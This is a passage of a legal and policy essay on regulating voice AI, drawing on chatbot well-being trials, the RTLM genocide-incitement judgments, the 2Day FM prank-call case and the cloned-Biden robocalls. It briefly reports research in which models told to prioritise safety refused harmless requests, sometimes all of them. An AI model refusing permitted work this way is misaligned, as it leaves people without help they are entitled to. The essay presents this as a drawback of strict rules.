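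*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports an experiment that measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers had registered their main question in advance, which was whether people who used the engaging voice would differ on these measures from those who typed or used the neutral voice. Registration stops researchers from choosing whichever comparison turns out to look interesting.

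In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whether they typed or talked, but this doesn't prove that the extra use harmed them, because lonely people may use a chatbot more. The first version, in March 2025, had reported that voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that this advantage faded with heavy use. Accounts of the trial sometimes still repeat that finding.

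Roughly 330 people used each of the three modes, enough to make a large difference between voice and text unlikely at five minutes of use a day. But being paid $100 to use a chatbot that briefly is very unlike spending an evening with a companion chatbot one has chosen and named. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking or typing to one is good for people.

No later trial appears to have repeated the comparison between voice and text over several weeks. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used data from the same trial and found that daily conversations made people more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI and less willing to do so with a human, but only when the conversations became personal. The same paper reports two experiments in which people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience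 to an AI or a stranger. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose an AI the next time, even if they had first asked for a human. Both experiments used only text, so an AI evidently doesn't need a voice to change whom people turn to.

Another trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), followed 296 new university students for two weeks. Those who texted another student each day became less lonely, but those who chatted with a supportive AI did no better than those who wrote one sentence in a journal. The trial did not test spoken conversation, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the comparison by Fang and colleagues.

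### Human-sounding voices and what people tell them

People can find a voice more human without being more influenced by it. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) argues that researchers should examine the two effects separately. *What's the Difference?* (2026) did so in an experiment on self-diagnosis, in which participants received help from an AI with either a human-like or a machine-like voice. Participants rated the two voices differently on seven of eight qualities.

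The AI had a large effect on whether people changed their diagnosis, how confident they were and how long they took, but its voice made no detectable difference to any of these. The AI shifted confidence by about one point on the study's scale, and this effect differed between the two voices by 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. This suggests that a flat, mechanical voice could influence people as much as a human-sounding one giving the same advice.

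Voice might also do harm by getting people to reveal more, but the evidence is mixed. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews conducted by an AI. People who spoke used more than three times as many words as those who typed, and raised somewhat more themes. They did not say they were more willing to open up, and 55% of all participants would rather have typed, citing comfort and privacy. According to the survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people in the trial by Fang and colleagues disclosed most about themselves in text, perhaps because nobody can overhear typing. Users of a voice product may therefore say more than they would in text but disclose less about themselves.

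### The case for stricter rules

In these experiments, models complied with unsuitable requests about as often in writing as aloud, and people became no lonelier or more dependent from talking than from typing. For adults who use voice AI for short periods, these results give little support to the usual argument for treating voice more strictly than text, which is that a voice is more intimate and therefore more powerful, much as Lord Hoffmann said of broadcasting. A law that restricted a companion chatbot's voice but not its text would miss most of the harm that researchers have found.

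There is much less evidence about the people regulators worry about most. None of these trials studied young children with talking toys, or people who spend hours a day with an AI companion. A legislator could reasonably regulate talking toys more strictly until such studies exist, since a child loses little by waiting for a safer toy. But the reason would be the child's age, and it would apply equally to a tablet that displayed the same answers to a child who could read.

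Stricter instructions also have a drawback. When Yang and colleagues told models to put safety first, the models refused more of the harmless requests, in some cases all of them. A voice assistant under a broad duty of caution might well refuse to help the rescuer at the car window and still explain the drill to the child, since neither mistake comes from too little caution about words.

A narrower duty has better support. If a company's model can tell from a voice that the speaker is a child, the company should make sure the model answers in a way that suits a child. Text chatbots don't need an equivalent rule because they have no voice to hear. The main objection is that the model would have to assess the age of everyone who speaks to it, and could infer much else at the same time. In VoxSafeBench, Gemini-3-Flash guessed a speaker's income group from the voice alone in 51.7% of cases, compared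 with 33.3% by chance, and most of the models rarely refused to guess. A law could let the model use a child's voice to adjust its answer but forbid the company to keep a record of what the model inferred.

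## Rwanda's RTLM and incitement by radio

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station in Rwanda, was most dangerous to the people its listeners might kill, whereas in the cases so far the people at risk were mostly the listeners themselves.

RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993, nearly three years after the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army led by refugees from the Tutsi minority, invaded Rwanda. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana, a member of the Hutu majority and RTLM's largest shareholder. Hutu extremists took over the government, and by late July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi. A United Nations court, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), later tried two of RTLM's founders, the historian Ferdinand Nahimana and the lawyer Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, together with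 a newspaper editor, Hassan Ngeze.

### How the presenters spoke

RTLM was fun to listen to. Witnesses at the trial remembered that young people enjoyed its music and that it played in bars, taxis, offices and markets. The ICTR's trial judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze* (2003), quotes many of the broadcasts. In late May 1994 the presenter Kantano Habimana greeted some young men guarding a trench near a slaughterhouse. He said he had found them dancing the day before, recommended the drug they had given him because it seemed to make people brave, and told them to let no "cockroach" past.

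Presenters often accused people by joking about them. On 15 March 1994, Noël Hitimana wished Marc Zuberi good day with an ironic laugh and said that this former banana haulier had built a huge house with the rebels' money. He then described an old man with one eye nearly out of its socket who often visited the RPF's base. Hitimana said he would not name the man, but that people in his neighbourhood knew him.

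RTLM's presenters also used listeners' calls as material. Valerie Bemeriki reported that people had telephoned to promise the army their support, with spears and bows if necessary, which let her present a call to arms as news of what listeners were saying. In July Habimana wondered on air why the rebels who used to ring him had stopped, concluded that they must be dead, and suggested a song to celebrate.

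Some broadcasts identified people precisely enough for listeners to find them. On 14 March the editor-in-chief, Gaspard Gahigi, read out a letter from an RPF member that named the man's relatives. An investigator later learned that the man's whole family, including his children, had died in the genocide. On 7 or 8 April the station gave the number plate of a car that it said was carrying rebels, and almost immediately men at a roadblock stopped the car and killed the four people in it. Kigali's prosecutor at the time, François-Xavier Nsanzuwera, testified that being named on RTLM was "a death sentence" even before the genocide began.

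The meaning of RTLM's vocabulary depended heavily on context, so a literal translation of a broadcast could miss the instruction in it. *Inyenzi* means cockroach, but it was also the name of an armed group that Tutsi refugees had formed decades earlier, and presenters used it for the RPF and often for Tutsi in general. *Inkotanyi* meant an RPF soldier or, in many broadcasts, any Tutsi. *Gukora*, to work, could mean to kill. The judges found that "be vigilant", which sounds like ordinary wartime advice, had become code on RTLM for attacking people in supposed self-defence.

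### Purpose, tone and context at the trial

The prosecution had several hundred tapes. RTLM also broadcast some history, news and political argument, and the trial judges had to distinguish these from incitement. They took their principles largely from the European Court of Human Rights.

The judges first considered the speaker's purpose, which they inferred mainly from the language. A broadcaster may air racist views to inform people, but must clearly distance itself from those views. The European Court of Human Rights had protected a Danish journalist who interviewed racist youths on television, partly because his introduction made clear that he did not share their views. RTLM's defence similarly pointed out that Habimana had interviewed an RPF leader. But Habimana had introduced his guest by mocking tall Tutsi and the amount of milk they drank, and the judges concluded that he felt contempt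 for the man and was boasting of his own tolerance.

The judges treated tone as evidence of purpose. RTLM had claimed that Tutsi owned 70% of Rwanda's taxis and, separately, that Tutsi "are the ones who have all the money". The judges considered the first statement informational, even if it caused resentment. In the second, Habimana generalised about Tutsi as a whole and was audibly hostile. The judges wrote that a statement's tone is "as relevant to this determination as is its content". Nahimana's testimony supported their point, because he said he would have expressed the same reality in different language. Even so, the judges did not count the remark about money as direct incitement, because it contained no call to action.

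Like the English judges in Gaunt's case, the judges in the RTLM case listened to the recordings. They heard them in Kinyarwanda and decided that "the ridiculing laugh and the nasty sneer" had greatly increased the effect of the words. They thought radio was more dangerous than print because it is immediate and a human voice conveys fear and urgency.

The judges considered context, because an ethnic insult is more likely to lead to violence when killings are already under way. They also considered who held power. Courts protect political speech especially strongly because governments tend to suppress minorities and opponents, but RTLM spoke for the majority and supported the state. The judges therefore thought its remarks about ethnicity deserved more scrutiny than an opposition station's would. They still protected a good deal of speech about ethnicity. In December 1993, for example, Barayagwiza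 described on air how his parents had to work for Tutsi when he was a child, and the judges called this a moving account that fell within freedom of expression.

Incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so the prosecution did not have to prove that a broadcast caused a death. The judges still treated the genocide that followed as part of the evidence that RTLM had intended it. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because words can have consequences that the speaker did not intend. The broadcasts themselves were much better evidence. On 4 June 1994, for instance, Habimana called for the extermination of the Inkotanyi because they belonged to one ethnic group, and told listeners to recognise them by their height and small noses.

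The judges convicted all three men of genocide, incitement and other crimes. They sentenced Nahimana and Ngeze to life imprisonment and Barayagwiza to 35 years.

### What the appeal judges narrowed

The judgment worried some people who had no sympathy for RTLM. In a brief for the appeal, the Justice Initiative (2006), a human rights organisation, accepted that the facts justified severe sentences but urged "the greatest care" in deciding when a journalist's words become an international crime. The organisation's later account, *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al*, argues that the trial judges blurred the difference between hate speech and international crimes.

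The ICTR's appeal judges said in the summary they delivered in court, *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2007), that hate speech amounts to inciting genocide only if it directly calls for genocide. The call does not have to be explicit. A judge may consider the context and how the audience understood the words, so a presenter who told listeners to "work" could still be guilty.

The appeal judges applied this test to the broadcasts from January to 6 April 1994 that the trial judgment had discussed, and found that none directly incited genocide. These included Hitimana's joke about Zuberi, and also Gahigi's reading of the letter, even though the letter writer's family later died. The judges also found no proof that the broadcasts before 6 April had contributed significantly to the killings. They upheld the findings of incitement and of a significant contribution to the killings for broadcasts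 after that date. They ruled out convictions for anything RTLM aired in 1993, because the tribunal could try only crimes committed in 1994 and incitement is complete as soon as somebody speaks the words. Earlier broadcasts could still help explain later ones.

The result is uncomfortable, since naming somebody in March could be as deadly as naming them in April. But if judges could treat hostile political talk as incitement because of what happened weeks later, governments would have a powerful way to punish their critics.

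Nahimana had not spoken in the broadcasts after 6 April, and the appeal judges found no evidence that he had played an active part in them. They therefore overturned his convictions for instigating genocide and for personally inciting it. He remained guilty of incitement and persecution as a superior who knew or had reason to know that his subordinates were committing these crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. His sentence fell to 30 years.

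Nahimana said that extremists had taken over the station and might have named him on air if he had tried to stop them. But the trial judges had found that he intervened in late June or early July to stop RTLM's attacks on General Roméo Dallaire, the UN peacekeeping commander, and that the attacks stopped. Presumably he could also have tried to stop the station's attacks on the Tutsi.

Barayagwiza had sat on the same committee, which ran the station, and signed cheques for it alongside Nahimana. The appeal judges accepted that he controlled its staff before 6 April, but overturned his convictions for its broadcasts because they found too little evidence that he still did afterwards. In the full judgment, the ICTR defined control as the "material ability to prevent or punish" the crimes, for which a formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient.

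### How much violence the station caused

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to estimate how many killings RTLM caused, which the tribunal did not have to do. Rwanda's hills can block radio signals, so two similar villages could have very different reception. He calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM, using details of the station's transmitters and software that models radio waves. He then compared this with the number of people whom local courts had prosecuted for violence in the genocide. The courts had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 432,000 for less organised violence.

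The method works only if the hills affected violence solely through radio reception, once the analysis accounts for other differences between villages. That might not hold if, for example, remote valleys with poor reception were also harder for militias to reach. Yanagizawa-Drott also tested reception of another station that did not call for genocide and found no effect on violence. This makes it less likely that villages with good reception were more violent for some other reason.

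He found that an increase of one standard deviation in RTLM's coverage, a typical difference between villages, raised participation in the violence by 12–13%. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to the station, or roughly 10% of the total. The 10% is a share of the people prosecuted, so it does not mean that RTLM caused 10% of the deaths.

The broadcasts also affected villages that could not receive them. Militia violence was higher where more people in neighbouring villages had reception. These spillovers accounted for about 16,000 militia perpetrators, compared with 6,000 for reception in the perpetrators' own villages. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover among people outside the militias. A likely explanation is that the radio persuaded some local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

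The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed perpetrators, argued in 2007 that RTLM was not a main cause of the genocide, partly because its reception was patchy and its most violent broadcasts came after much of the killing. In a passage that Yanagizawa-Drott quotes, Straus wrote that RTLM had "instigated a limited number of acts of violence", influenced some key people and reinforced what local leaders were already saying. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because even on the higher estimate about 90% of the perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM.

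In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018), who worked for an American free-speech organisation, criticises the estimate itself. Danning points out that being able to receive a station is different from listening to it, and that researchers studying other countries had often checked, for instance with surveys, that people with better reception listened or watched more. In Rwanda, the signal also reached only a tenth of the area of the median village, and it covered at least half the area in just 104 of 1,065 villages. When Danning tested the model on villages left out of the calculation, including radio reception did not improve its predictions.

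This last test is less damaging than it sounds, because a real but modest effect can be hard to see in predictions for individual villages, which differed in many other ways. Using reception as a rough substitute for listening would also normally understate an effect. But Danning is right that the figure of 51,000 depends heavily on one study, whose result is unusually high compared with other research on the station. It seems safer to conclude that RTLM added to the violence than to rely on any particular number.

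### Attempts to silence the station

Rwanda's minister of information was the first to try to restrain RTLM. The station had an agreement with the government that forbade it to promote ethnic division, and in October 1993 the minister wrote to it about its broadcasts. At meetings with him in November and February, Nahimana and Barayagwiza admitted that journalists had made mistakes and promised to correct them. The station then ridiculed him on air. He was preparing a case against RTLM for the cabinet when he and his family were murdered on 7 April 1994. The licensing systems described earlier depend on a state that wants its rules followed, but in Rwanda the president was the station's largest shareholder.

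During the genocide, people in Rwanda repeatedly pleaded with the historian Alison Des Forges to "stop that radio". In May 1994 the campaign group Reporters Without Borders took the plea to the United Nations. Dallaire wanted another country to jam the broadcasts by sending a stronger signal on the same frequency, so that listeners couldn't make out the words. The United States had a suitable aircraft, but Pentagon officials advised against using it in early May. They argued that the plane would cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and would need protection, that mountains would make jamming less effective, and that international law on broadcasting was an obstacle. Supporters of jamming could reply that the cost was trivial, and that the Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide and punish incitement to it.

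The supporters of jamming had the better argument on cost and law. It is less certain how many lives jamming would have saved, because militias had already killed a large share of the victims by early May and most perpetrators did not need the radio to persuade them. But RTLM also broadcast where militias could find particular people, and jamming could have interrupted those broadcasts even if it changed nobody's mind. Des Forges testified that potential victims listened as much as they could, out of fear, so jamming might also have deprived some Tutsi of warnings.

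A company that runs a voice AI on its own servers can switch it off entirely or for a single region or customer, without needing an aircraft to jam a signal. But this doesn't help if the company supports the violence, as RTLM's owners did.

### A different message for each listener

Radio can coordinate people because they know that others have heard the same words. Nsanzuwera crossed at least four roadblocks on 10 April 1994, and the men at every one were listening to RTLM. Each man could tell the others had also heard that the Tutsi were the enemy and that the government would not punish anyone for killing them. Joining an attack is less risky for someone who expects his neighbours to join too.

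A voice AI speaking to each of these men separately would be worse at this, because a man who believed what he heard still wouldn't know whether his neighbour had heard it. An AI could tell him that thousands of others were ready, but he would have only its word for that. Private conversations may therefore be less suited than radio to starting mass violence. The spillovers in Yanagizawa-Drott's study weaken this argument, though. If a few persuaded leaders can recruit others in person, an AI would only have to convince the leaders.

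Private speech also makes it easier to deceive people. In May 1994 RTLM invited patriotic Tutsi to come out and join the Hutu at the roadblocks, and Charles Kalinjabo, a professor, left his hiding place to do so. The station then told its listeners to look for their enemies at the roadblocks, and the men there killed him. Because RTLM had only one signal, its victims could hear what it told the killers. Another Tutsi man heard an April announcement telling people to return to their homes, did not trust the station, and stayed away. Most of those who went home died. A voice AI could give the invitation to one person and the location to another without either hearing the other's message.

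This would also make prosecution harder. Anybody with a cassette recorder could tape RTLM, and an expert witness could compare its broadcasts over months. With voice AI, an investigator would need the company's records of many separate conversations, some of which might be innocent on their own.

Coded speech also makes incitement harder to identify. A filter that looks for forbidden words would miss "work" and "be vigilant" but might block a history lesson about the Inyenzi. The trial judges in Nahimana's case followed an earlier judgment in which the tribunal had considered whether the intended audience immediately understood what the speaker meant. The judges could hear from Rwandan witnesses on that question. A company whose voice AI speaks dozens of languages would need people who know the local euphemisms, and would have to keep consulting them because new ones appear quickly in a conflict.

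### Incitement at a roadblock

Private speech may not count as incitement to genocide, because the crime must be public. Callixte Kalimanzira was the second most senior official in Rwanda's interior ministry, according to the International Crimes Database. In April 1994 he handed a rifle to a man at one roadblock and told everyone there that it was for killing Tutsi. At another roadblock he urged the guards to carry weapons against "the enemy" and forced an unarmed man into his vehicle. The trial judges convicted him of direct and public incitement.

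The ICTR (2010) overturned this finding on appeal. In the tribunal's other incitement cases, people had spoken to crowds of between about 100 and 5,000, used the media, or addressed the public through loudspeakers. The singer Simon Bikindi, for example, received 15 years for calling on people along a public road to kill Tutsi (International Crimes Database, *Simon Bikindi v. The Prosecutor*). Kalimanzira had spoken only to the men guarding the roadblocks. A bystander watched at the second roadblock but did not feel that Kalimanzira's words applied to him.

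The appeal judges also examined how the Genocide Convention was written. Its drafters had deliberately removed private incitement, meaning conversations, private meetings and messages, but kept incitement through speeches, the press, radio, cinema and "other ways of reaching the public". The judges thought Kalimanzira's words were closer to a "conversation".

A person who privately prompts somebody to commit genocide can still be guilty of instigating it, but only if the crime takes place, whereas public incitement is punishable even if everybody ignores it. The appeal judges upheld Kalimanzira's conviction for helping with a massacre at Kabuye hill.

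Someone talking to a voice AI alone in a bedroom would be having a conversation in the drafters' sense, so an isolated reply encouraging that person to kill would probably not be public incitement. The answer is less clear if an organisation programmed an AI to telephone a million people and urge each one to attack a minority. Each call would be private, but together the calls would surely be a way of reaching the public, and the organisation would have intended that. Kalimanzira's case doesn't settle this, because he had no wider audience in mind. A court might also hesitate if the AI had worded every call differently, although Bikindi presumably varied his wording along the road too.

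### Failing to prevent what a model says

Nahimana's liability as a superior looks like a promising model for AI developers, since he too was responsible for words he did not say. Control is the easiest part to apply to AI, because a company that hosts a voice AI can retrain it or shut it down, and the AI cannot threaten to denounce the company on air. The test of practical ability also helps when several companies are involved, as when OpenAI could suspend the company that made the Kumma teddy bear.

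In the ICTR's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*, the appeal judges accepted that Barayagwiza had substantial influence over his party's militants, but found that without other evidence this did not prove he could prevent or punish their crimes. A developer that had published a model's weights would be in a similar position, because it would have shaped the model's output but could no longer stop it.

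The knowledge requirement is harder to apply to voice AI. RTLM's managers could turn on a radio, and the minister had complained to them in person, but nobody at a company hears most of the conversations its voice AI has. International tribunals have held that a superior must at least have had information that put him on notice, and that failing to look for such information is not by itself a crime. This rule would favour an AI company that ran no tests and kept no record of complaints, so a law for developers would have to add a duty to look for such information.

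The model also cannot be the subordinate, because a superior is responsible for a crime committed by another person. According to the IRMCT's *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, a summary of case law from the tribunal's successor, incitement to genocide requires an intent to incite others to commit it, which itself implies genocidal intent. Habimana could have that intent, but the law does not recognise any in a model. The doctrine would therefore fit only if a person, such as a customer who wrote the model's instructions, used it to incite genocide and the developer knew and did nothing. Even then, the customer would have to count as the developer's subordinate, and few customers do.

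A broadcasting licence avoids these problems because nobody has to prove that the company's managers knew. That is fair when the usual penalty is a published finding or a fine, but it would be unfair if the penalty were 30 years in prison. If a voice AI praised a massacre because of a fault nobody had noticed, the developer should have to correct the fault and perhaps pay a penalty. Prosecutors should investigate if its managers had read the complaints and left the AI running.

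## Impersonation in a radio prank and in cloned-voice calls

On 4 December 2012, the Sydney radio station 2Day FM broadcast a recording of two of its presenters calling a London hospital, pretending to be the Queen and Prince Charles, and obtaining details of a patient's condition. Managers had vetted the recording before it aired, and the Australian regulator could act against the company that held the station's licence. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls from what sounded like President Biden. American investigators had to trace those calls through three companies before they reached the man who had ordered them.

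### The call to the hospital

The Duchess of Cambridge was in the King Edward VII Hospital with severe morning sickness when the presenters, Mel Greig and Michael Christian, made the prank call at about 5.25 a.m. London time. They had started on the programme the day before. ACMA's *Investigation Report No. 2928* (2014) includes a transcript of the call. Greig pretended to be the Queen and asked for "Kate please my granddaughter". The woman who answered put them through to a nurse, who told them that the Duchess had arrived dehydrated but was now stable and asleep, and that they could visit after nine.

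The presenters apparently didn't expect to get past the switchboard. While they waited, Christian told Greig that her accent "sucked", and two colleagues were ready to play the royal corgis. But the staff had little reason to suspect a hoax at that hour, and few people would ask the Queen to prove who she was. Evidently, a poor imitation can work if the story is plausible and the victim is reluctant to ask questions.

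2Day FM aired the recording at 9.04 p.m. Sydney time, more than four and a half hours after making it. The station told ACMA that it had rung the hospital five more times to ask for consent. The inquest heard of four such calls, according to Gulf Times' *Death of nurse who took prank call ruled suicide*. The station never obtained consent, and it repeated the broadcast the next day.

Jacintha Saldanha, the nurse who answered the phone, died by suicide three days later. SBS's *Prank call nurse took own life* reports that the coroner found the hoax was "clearly pressing on her mind", along with difficulties with a colleague, but that her death was not reasonably foreseeable. British prosecutors had already decided not to charge the presenters.

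ACMA examined how the station had treated the two women, and whether it could have predicted that the broadcast would humiliate them and endanger their jobs. It did not base its case on the death. The presenters' tone counted in the station's favour. Jon Gaunt had shouted at his guest, but ACMA described this call as "polite and light-hearted" and found no breach of the code's decency rule. Judging the broadcast by the presenters' manner would therefore have missed what was wrong with it.

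ACMA found two other breaches of the code. Stations may not broadcast the words of an identifiable person without that person's knowledge or consent. 2Day FM argued that listeners could not identify the women because it had never named them. ACMA replied that the station had left their voices undisguised, that the recording included the hospital's name, and that worldwide interest in the Duchess made it likely that somebody would identify them. Colleagues can also recognise a woman by her voice, even if strangers cannot.

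2Day FM also broke a rule against treating participants in a "highly exploitative manner". The station said that the joke was on the presenters and their bad impressions. ACMA thought that the broadcast made the employees look gullible and that the deception was deliberate, even if its success was a surprise. The delay before the broadcast made the station's position worse because it gave 2Day FM an afternoon and an evening to reconsider, whereas Gaunt could at least say that he had lost his temper live.

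Greig later told the inquest she wished she had tried harder to stop the call from airing. Her employer, Southern Cross Austereo, accepted full responsibility and said presenters "are not the final decision makers", in a statement quoted in Mumbrella's *Ex-2DayFM DJ Mel Greig says broadcasters need to amend policies*. ACMA, as usual, dealt with the licensee, although the public blamed the two presenters.

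### An offence without a conviction

A commercial radio licence in Australia prohibits the station from using its service to commit an offence. ACMA found that 2Day FM had breached this condition by broadcasting the recorded call, not by impersonating the Queen. In New South Wales it is generally a crime to record a private conversation without the consent of the people taking part, and a further crime to publish the recording.

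The station's lawyers argued that neither federal nor state law applied to the recording. The federal law on intercepting telephone calls covers a call only while it is travelling over the network, and 2Day FM's machine recorded the women after their words had reached the station's own equipment. The lawyers claimed that federal law nevertheless displaced the state law, which left the station "fortuitously fallen between two stools". ACMA agreed that the interception law did not apply, but it rejected the argument about state law because Parliament had shown no intention of making recordings lawful once a call had arrived.

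Today FM, the company that owned the station, went to court to stop the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) from finding that it had committed an offence before any criminal court had convicted it. A single judge ruled for ACMA, but three appeal judges ruled for the company. The High Court of Australia unanimously ruled for ACMA in *Australian Communications and Media Authority v Today FM (Sydney) Pty Ltd* (2015).

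They reasoned that committing an offence is different from being convicted of one. The licence condition mentions only the "commission" of an offence, which is a question of fact that ACMA can investigate. Another condition of the same licence forbids tobacco advertising, which is also a crime. If Today FM were right, ACMA could do nothing about a station that advertised cigarettes until a criminal court had convicted it. Justice Stephen Gageler pointed out that a prosecutor might never bring a case, and that under Today FM's argument ACMA could not even order a station to stop in the meantime.

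Today FM also argued that deciding who has committed a crime is a job for courts. The judges replied that ACMA was deciding whether a company had kept the conditions of its licence, not judging or punishing criminal guilt. ACMA could decide this on the balance of probabilities, using evidence that a criminal court would exclude. It could cancel a licence over an offence and maintain that decision after a criminal court had acquitted the company, because the court would have applied a different standard of proof to different evidence.

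The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) can open an investigation, conclude that a company broke the criminal law and then choose the sanction, which gives it a lot of power. In the subtitle of *Australian Communications and Media Authority v Today FM (Sydney) Pty Ltd*, Leith (2016) asked whether ACMA had become "Prosecutor, Judge and Jury". A company's customers may not notice that the finding is only administrative. The law provides some protection, since ACMA must hear from a company before it publishes damaging findings, and a tribunal can review a decision to suspend or cancel a licence.

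The High Court's approach is reasonable for a company that accepted conditions in return for a licence. It is harder to apply to a voice AI company, which usually has no licence to lose. Parliament could let a regulator decide, on the civil standard of proof, whether an AI company had used its product to break the law. But Parliament would first have to decide which companies had a duty not to use their products this way, and what the regulator could do to those that breached it.

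*Royal prank call 2DayFM hit with tighter license conditions* (2015) reports that 2Day FM agreed in July 2015 to broadcast a three-hour programme on mental illness and media ethics. The station also accepted staff training and a new licence condition. ACMA's chairman called this a "positive alternative" to a brief suspension, according to B&T's *Verdict Handed Down To SCA For Royal Prank Call*.

### Biden's voice in New Hampshire

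Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the New Hampshire calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) uses his emails, his payments and an interview with him to reconstruct how he did it. He wrote a script telling Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" instead of voting in the presidential primary two days later, although they could vote in both. He included the word "malarkey" because Biden was known for using it.

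A street magician used software from Eleven Labs to record the script in Biden's voice, and sent Kramer two versions the same day. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then sent a recording and a list of voters to a firm called Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls on the evening of Sunday 21 January.

Kramer also chose the false number that appeared on people's phones, which did as much as the voice to make the call believable. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one. The message told listeners to call the same number to stop further calls, so confused voters called the former chair during dinner.

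Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because the number was false, but an industry group that traces illegal calls found that a carrier, Lingo Telecom, had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company with the same owners, and identified Kramer as the client. The magician also talked to reporters, and three days later Kramer publicly admitted responsibility.

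He claimed he was demonstrating the need for rules on AI, like someone who smuggles an item through airport security to expose its flaws. His behaviour at the time doesn't fit that claim very well. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news report about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and he said nothing publicly for a month.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because of the seriousness of the case. It relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids transmitting false caller information in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The cloned voice helped show that Kramer meant to deceive voters, but it was not the violation. If he had displayed his own number, this law would not have applied, however closely the voice resembled Biden's.

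Lingo's mistake also concerned the number. American carriers label calls to show how confident they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo gave these calls the highest level of trust, according to JD Supra's *FCC Proposes $8 Million in Fines*. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, and Lingo settled by agreeing to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully.

The FCC had made a more powerful threat in February 2024, when it announced that other telephone companies could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with illegal calls within 48 hours. A carrier has very little to sell if it cannot connect calls to other networks. Nothing else in the case comes as close to the threat of losing a broadcasting licence, and the FCC could make this threat without waiting for a trial.

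New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges. His lawyers had argued that the calls suppressed no real vote because the national party did not recognise the primary, and that Biden was not a candidate because he had not entered it. The impersonation charge therefore depended on Biden's status in the election as well as on whether Kramer had copied his voice.

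The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine, which rested on a different law and did not require a criminal conviction. An agency and a jury can reach different results about the same calls, much as the High Court of Australia had accepted in the case of 2Day FM. This is an advantage when the criminal law predates the technology. It also means Kramer faced a $6 million penalty from officials even though a jury heard his defence and acquitted him. He had, however, chosen not to contest the FCC's case when invited to.

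### When a voice is artificial

The FCC issued its best-known decision on cloned voices 18 days after the New Hampshire calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and Congress wrote the law with recorded sales messages in mind. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the agency ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial because "a person is not speaking them".

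Callers who use such a voice therefore need the recipient's consent in advance, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. At the start of the call, they must identify who is responsible for it. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing, and callers must offer a way to refuse further calls. The FCC declined to exempt systems claimed to be as good as a live agent, so a voice AI that converses fluently must meet the same requirements as a recording.

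Automated calls with AI voices remain lawful if callers follow the rules. The law firm Wiley pointed this out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), correcting some headlines that said the FCC had made such calls illegal. The FCC's ruling covers only calls made to consumers, so it doesn't apply when a customer rings a company and an AI receptionist answers.

The ruling played no part in the penalties for the New Hampshire calls either. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the 1991 Act. The Act already covered the calls in any case, because they played a recorded message. The ruling matters more for live conversations, in which the AI composes each answer as it speaks instead of playing a recording.

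People who receive unlawful calls can sue for at least $500 per call. At that minimum, successful claims over all 9,581 calls would have totaled nearly $4.8 million. Such lawsuits help enforce the Act without the FCC having to investigate every caller, but they also make it important whether judges accept the FCC's interpretation.

Under the Hobbs Act, anyone who objected to an FCC order had to challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains. Many lower courts then treated the order as binding in later lawsuits. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about advertisements sent by fax. It held 6–3 that trial judges must decide for themselves what the law means while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view,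 according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025).

The AI ruling is still in force, but a company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC was wrong, even though the 60 days for seeking court review ended in April 2024. Judges may reach different answers. By the end of July 2025, federal judges in Illinois and Oregon had already disagreed about whether a text message counts as a telephone call under another part of the Act.

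The FCC should win this argument easily for an ordinary AI voice. A synthetic voice is artificial in the everyday sense, and an appeals court said in 2023, before the FCC's ruling, that an artificial voice includes one originated by AI. No one who commented on the FCC's proposal opposed the interpretation.

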